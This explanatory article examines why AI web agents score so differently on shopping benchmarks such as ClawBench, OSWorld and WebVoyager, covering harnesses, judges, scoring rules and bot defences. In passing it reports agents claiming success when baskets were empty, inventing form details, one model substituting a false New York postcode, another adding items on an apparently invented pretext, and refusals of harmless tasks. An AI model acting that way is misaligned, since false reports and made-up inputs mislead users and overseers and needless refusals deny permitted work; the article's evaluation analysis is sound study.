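Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures by hand. Some had more than one cause, so the counts add up to 29.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The site's defences against bots | 8 |
| The run ended just before the final request | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Endless repetition on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented details in a form | 2 |

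The bot defences sometimes took the form of a check rather than an outright refusal. GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on Zillow, a property site, and met a button that visitors must press and hold to prove they are human. The model recognised the obstacle but could not get past it, so it moved to another property site, where it also submitted nothing. Agents were easy to spot in such tests because they left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for people, and did not move the mouse between clicks.

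If the sample is representative, bot defences stopped Sonnet 4.6 on about 31 tasks. Leaving those tasks out would raise its success rate from 33 to about 42 percent, so bot defences would not explain most of its failures.

Zhang and colleagues attribute many failures, in six of the eight models, to hesitation before the final step, but the test itself probably ended the run they use as their main example. Sonnet 4.6 had put the right two products in the basket at Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop, and was typing the street address when the run ended. The interceptor had reacted to a request that the checkout page sent while the address was still empty. According to the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench* page, the interceptor shuts down the agent as soon as it catches a request.

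Something similar may have happened on DoorDash, a food delivery service, where Sonnet 4.6 had to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets with the fastest delivery. The researchers call this a false completion, in which the agent believed it had placed the order. But the statement they quote, "Both items are correct", refers only to the basket, and the agent then went on to check out. The checkout page sent an incomplete request, and the run ended before the agent had chosen a delivery speed. The judge also faulted the agent for choosing one box of 20, as instructed, because the person in the reference run had chosen two boxes of ten.

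The researchers don't report how many of the seven near misses ended this way. If all such attempts had succeeded, Sonnet 4.6's success rate would have been about 51 percent.

The other models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 quit 85 of its 153 runs, and in at least half of all its runs it sent no web request, so it never opened the site. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped acting in 131 runs, and GLM-5 ran out of time in 69. On a task to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle, Gemini 3 Flash spent 125 of 163 turns repeating an invalid command with small changes. Zhang and colleagues also mention refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task on safety grounds, but they give no count, and none of the 26 failures they examined was a refusal.

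### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, people scored all the attempts by two of the models. Zhang and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts matched the human ones on 93 percent of Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85 percent of GPT-5.4's. There is a large difference between the models that these percentages don't show.

The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's attempts and people passed 13. Their verdicts differed on 23 attempts, the sum of those two numbers, so they did not pass any of the same attempts.

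| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judge | 51 | 10 |
| Passed by people | 53 | 13 |
| Passed by both | 47 | 0 |
| Differing verdicts | 10 | 23 |

The judge and the people did not agree on a single GPT-5.4 success, so their 85 percent agreement comes entirely from attempts that both marked as failures. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with people on 140 of the 153, or 92 percent. If the judge had picked its ten passes at random, it would have had a 60 percent chance of agreeing with people on at least one success.

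The researchers do not comment on this. It may be a clerical error, such as comparing verdicts on two different sets of runs. The paper cites an appendix for a comparison covering four models, but that part of the appendix reports only on the interceptor. GPT-5.4's score would still be low, at 15 percent, if every attempt that either side passed were counted.

The interceptor does not determine most of these verdicts. Across all eight models, the judge passed about 215 attempts, but the interceptor caught a request in only 111 runs, so at least 104 attempts passed without an intercepted request. The rules allow this when, for instance, a site asks for phone verification, and for many payment tasks the interceptor has no request to look for.

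One of the successes the paper highlights also looks doubtful. Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes for Alex Green from Insurify, which serves only the United States. When the site rejected Green's Toronto postcode, the model entered a New York one, and the judge passed the attempt even though a driver in Toronto couldn't use those quotes.

### The same tasks with another harness

Zhang and colleagues ran all eight models in a harness called OpenClaw. The project later ran some of them on the same 153 tasks in another harness, Hermes. Ecosyste.ms reproduces the results.

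| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

The runs took place at different times, so changes to the sites may explain part of the difference. But all three models did much better, and GPT-5.4 completed four times as many tasks. The original scores are therefore weaker evidence of the models' abilities than they seem. The project's page still lists 33.3 percent as the top score, although its table contains higher ones.

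TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page describes a newer set of 130 tasks scored in two stages. The interceptor must first catch the right kind of final request. A model then checks the request's contents, so an agent that sends food to the wrong address fails. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model on these tasks as of mid-2026, reached the final request in 54.6 percent of them. It passed 44.6 percent under a lenient rule and 24.6 percent under a strict one.

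The lenient rule accepts a request if nothing in it contradicts the instruction, while the strict rule rejects it if anything is ambiguous. Suppose an agent is told to order AAA batteries, and the request it sends to the shop contains a product number but not the size. The lenient rule would pass the order, and the strict rule would fail it even if the number belonged to an AAA pack. The lenient score is probably closer to what buyers would get, but it also counts some wrong orders as successes because the request doesn't reveal the error.

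These results only cover models up to the first half of 2026. They don't include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude Fable or Gemini 4.

### Higher scores on other tests

Models have improved quickly on OSWorld, the 2024 test of desktop tasks. Walker (2026), in *OSWorld 2026*, gives an early top score of about 12 percent and a human baseline of 72.4 percent. By June 2026 the highest score on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, was 72.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but Walker put the leading agents at only about 66 percent in May. LLM Stats lists developers' own results, whereas XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site separately lists results that the test's creators produced under uniform settings. XLANG Lab's site also lets developers leave out 8 of the 369 tasks, which can change a score by a point or two.

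These scores don't transfer directly to shopping. Epoch AI notes that the test uses software that is less common than what most people have, though it suspects this matters little. A more serious weakness is that a script by D'Oro and colleagues that repeats clicks scored almost as high.

OSWorld 2.0 replaces these short tasks with 108 long ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes, with both times taken from simulations. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent.

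Astra's 72.6 percent is a partial score, meaning the average share of a task's checkpoints that an agent passes. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints on average. If every checkpoint had equal weight, an agent that missed one in each task would have a partial score of 96 percent and a binary accuracy of zero. In a battery order, the missed checkpoint could be the payment. Epoch AI reports that binary accuracy is low even for the leading models.

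OpenAI also used the offline part of the test, where no website could block the agent or show it an unexpected pop-up. The improvement from 65.7 to 72.6 percent is good evidence that Astra handles software better and faster, but it doesn't measure how often a real shop would let Astra buy something.

Most comparisons that include the newest models cover professional work. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* page ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on Agents' Last Exam with 45.9 percent of 122 tasks, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4 percent each, GPT-6 Astra with 42.6 percent and Gemini 4 Argon with 40.2 percent. Carbon leads Astra by four tasks. In its announcement, OpenAI reports 59.3 percent for Astra on a test of the same name, and Snorkel AI also lists a partial score of 73.1 percent for the model.

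*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Hong points out that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, yet neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. That failure is weak evidence about whether they can order batteries, because an order only has to match a short list of conditions, while work for a research group has to satisfy a demanding reader.

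Using the newest model may make little difference for a simple purchase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult or long tasks but expects it to be no better than Opus 5.5 for most household uses.

Models also score well on some tests that are closer to shopping. The largest of the computer-use models described in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) completed 600 of the 812 tasks on WebArena-Verified, or 74 percent. Its success rate was almost the same, 73.3 percent, on the 374 tasks that required a lasting change to a site, so the result doesn't depend on easy look-up tasks. But the rate fell to 35.4 percent on the 48 tasks that involved more than one site, as comparing battery prices at several shops does.

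*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tracks the state of a site as an agent works. Claude's computer-use agent completed 82.8 percent of shopping tasks and 86.1 percent of food tasks, while OpenAI's completed 78.9 and 81.1 percent. On exploration, which is scored separately, Claude's agent succeeded in 98.9 percent of the shopping tasks, so most of its failures there came after exploration. Smaller models' results varied much more between kinds of site. UI-TARS, for example, completed 65.6 percent of food tasks but only 16.7 percent of shopping tasks.

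### A reporter's pizza and a forecast burrito

In *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house*, a Tom's Guide reporter tried ChatGPT agent a few months after OpenAI launched it in 2025. The reporter gave it an address, let it choose the pizza and asked it to check before paying. The agent picked a nearby Domino's without trouble, then added three pizzas at random and removed two. It took about five minutes to open the basket. Near the end it added chicken wings, supposedly to reach a minimum order, although the reporter had never encountered one there.

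After 15 to 20 minutes, the agent handed over to the reporter, who had to enter the remaining details and pay. Two harder requests ended the same way but took longer. Asked for the best-rated pizza place in the city, the agent at one point chose a kebab van. Asked to order from a particular restaurant, it spent 10 to 15 minutes finding a delivery service that listed it, then repeatedly added a pizza to the basket and removed it.

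Though slow, the agent reached the final step all three times. It then handed over to the reporter, who had asked to confirm the payment, so this doesn't show that the agent couldn't pay. But a purchase that takes 20 minutes and includes unwanted chicken wings saves the user no effort. Three requests by one person are also too few to estimate a success rate.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecasts that advertisements in mid-2025 will present agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito on DoorDash. In the scenario, the agents ask users to confirm purchases and struggle to attract wide use.

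The pizza trial fits this description well. The agent worked through an ordinary restaurant's website, made silly mistakes and left the payment to its user. The forecast about use has also held up, perhaps for longer than expected, since Uber was still getting very few orders from outside agents in late 2026. But the forecast was about what companies would advertise, which is much easier to predict than how often orders arrive. Even in April 2026, the DoorDash attempt that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail ended without a valid order.

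The coffee and pizza trials of 2026 left payment or approval to people, so they give little evidence about unaided orders. Jozefiak (2026), who normally prefers Anthropic's models, reports in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* that Astra was a generation ahead at using a computer. This is one person's impression of work on their own system, and it doesn't include a count of failures.

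### Why the scores differ so much

A percentage score depends on both the model's ability and several choices made by the people who run the test. Some comparisons change roughly one of these factors at a time.

| What changed | Comparison | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ClawBench, in OpenClaw and in Hermes | 33.3% | 56.9% |
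| Rule for success | Claude Opus 4.7 on the newer ClawBench tasks, strict and lenient | 24.6% | 44.6% |
| Tasks counted | One agent on all WebVoyager tasks and on those still possible | 60.3% | 69.2% |
| Site | OpenAI's Operator on booking.com and apple.com | 35% | 100% |
| Site design | Several models on an ordinary site and one built for agents | 49.3% | 89.3% |

The best scores on the original OSWorld rose from about 12 to over 70 percent in roughly two years, so a model's age matters more over longer periods than the first row suggests. But changing only the harness moved Sonnet 4.6's score by 24 points. When a headline compares one company's new agent with another's old one, the difference in scores may therefore come from their harnesses.

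The Operator figures come from *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), in which people scored the agent's attempts on live sites. Operator completed 68.6 percent of the tasks overall, compared with 61.3 percent on Online-Mind2Web. Its results on single sites show how much a test's average depends on the sites its designers pick. Hotel bookings usually involve dates, filters and room types, so the gap between booking.com and apple.com may come from harder tasks as well as from the pages themselves.

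*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) better isolates the effect of page design. Agents fully succeeded in 74 of 150 attempts on an ordinary site and 134 of 150 on a version designed to be easy for software to read and use. On the ordinary site, they often gave roughly the right answer but missed a detail or a condition. Even on the improved site, some agents chose the wrong product or overlooked a constraint, as did agents that used structured calls.

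Access to sites has a smaller but still noticeable effect. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were out of date or because no agent could complete them from the researchers' network. That raised one agent's success rate by nine points. The paper's agent presented itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and did not try to get past bot checks. On Online-Mind2Web, removing the 20 tasks on sites that blocked the researchers' network raised the rate only from 25.7 to 26.1 percent. The model judge had accepted 17 of the agent's attempts at the 107 removed WebVoyager tasks, so either some of those tasks were possible or the judge was wrong.

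How a test confirms the result can matter more than access. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes an offline version of WebVoyager that checks which pages an agent visited, whether it met the conditions in the instruction, and what the site's database recorded. Five models scored between 12.8 and 33.1 points lower on it than their developers had reported for the live version. False successes may not account for the whole drop, because the sites differ as well as the checks. But some agents reported success when the database showed that the basket was empty or that they had never submitted the booking.
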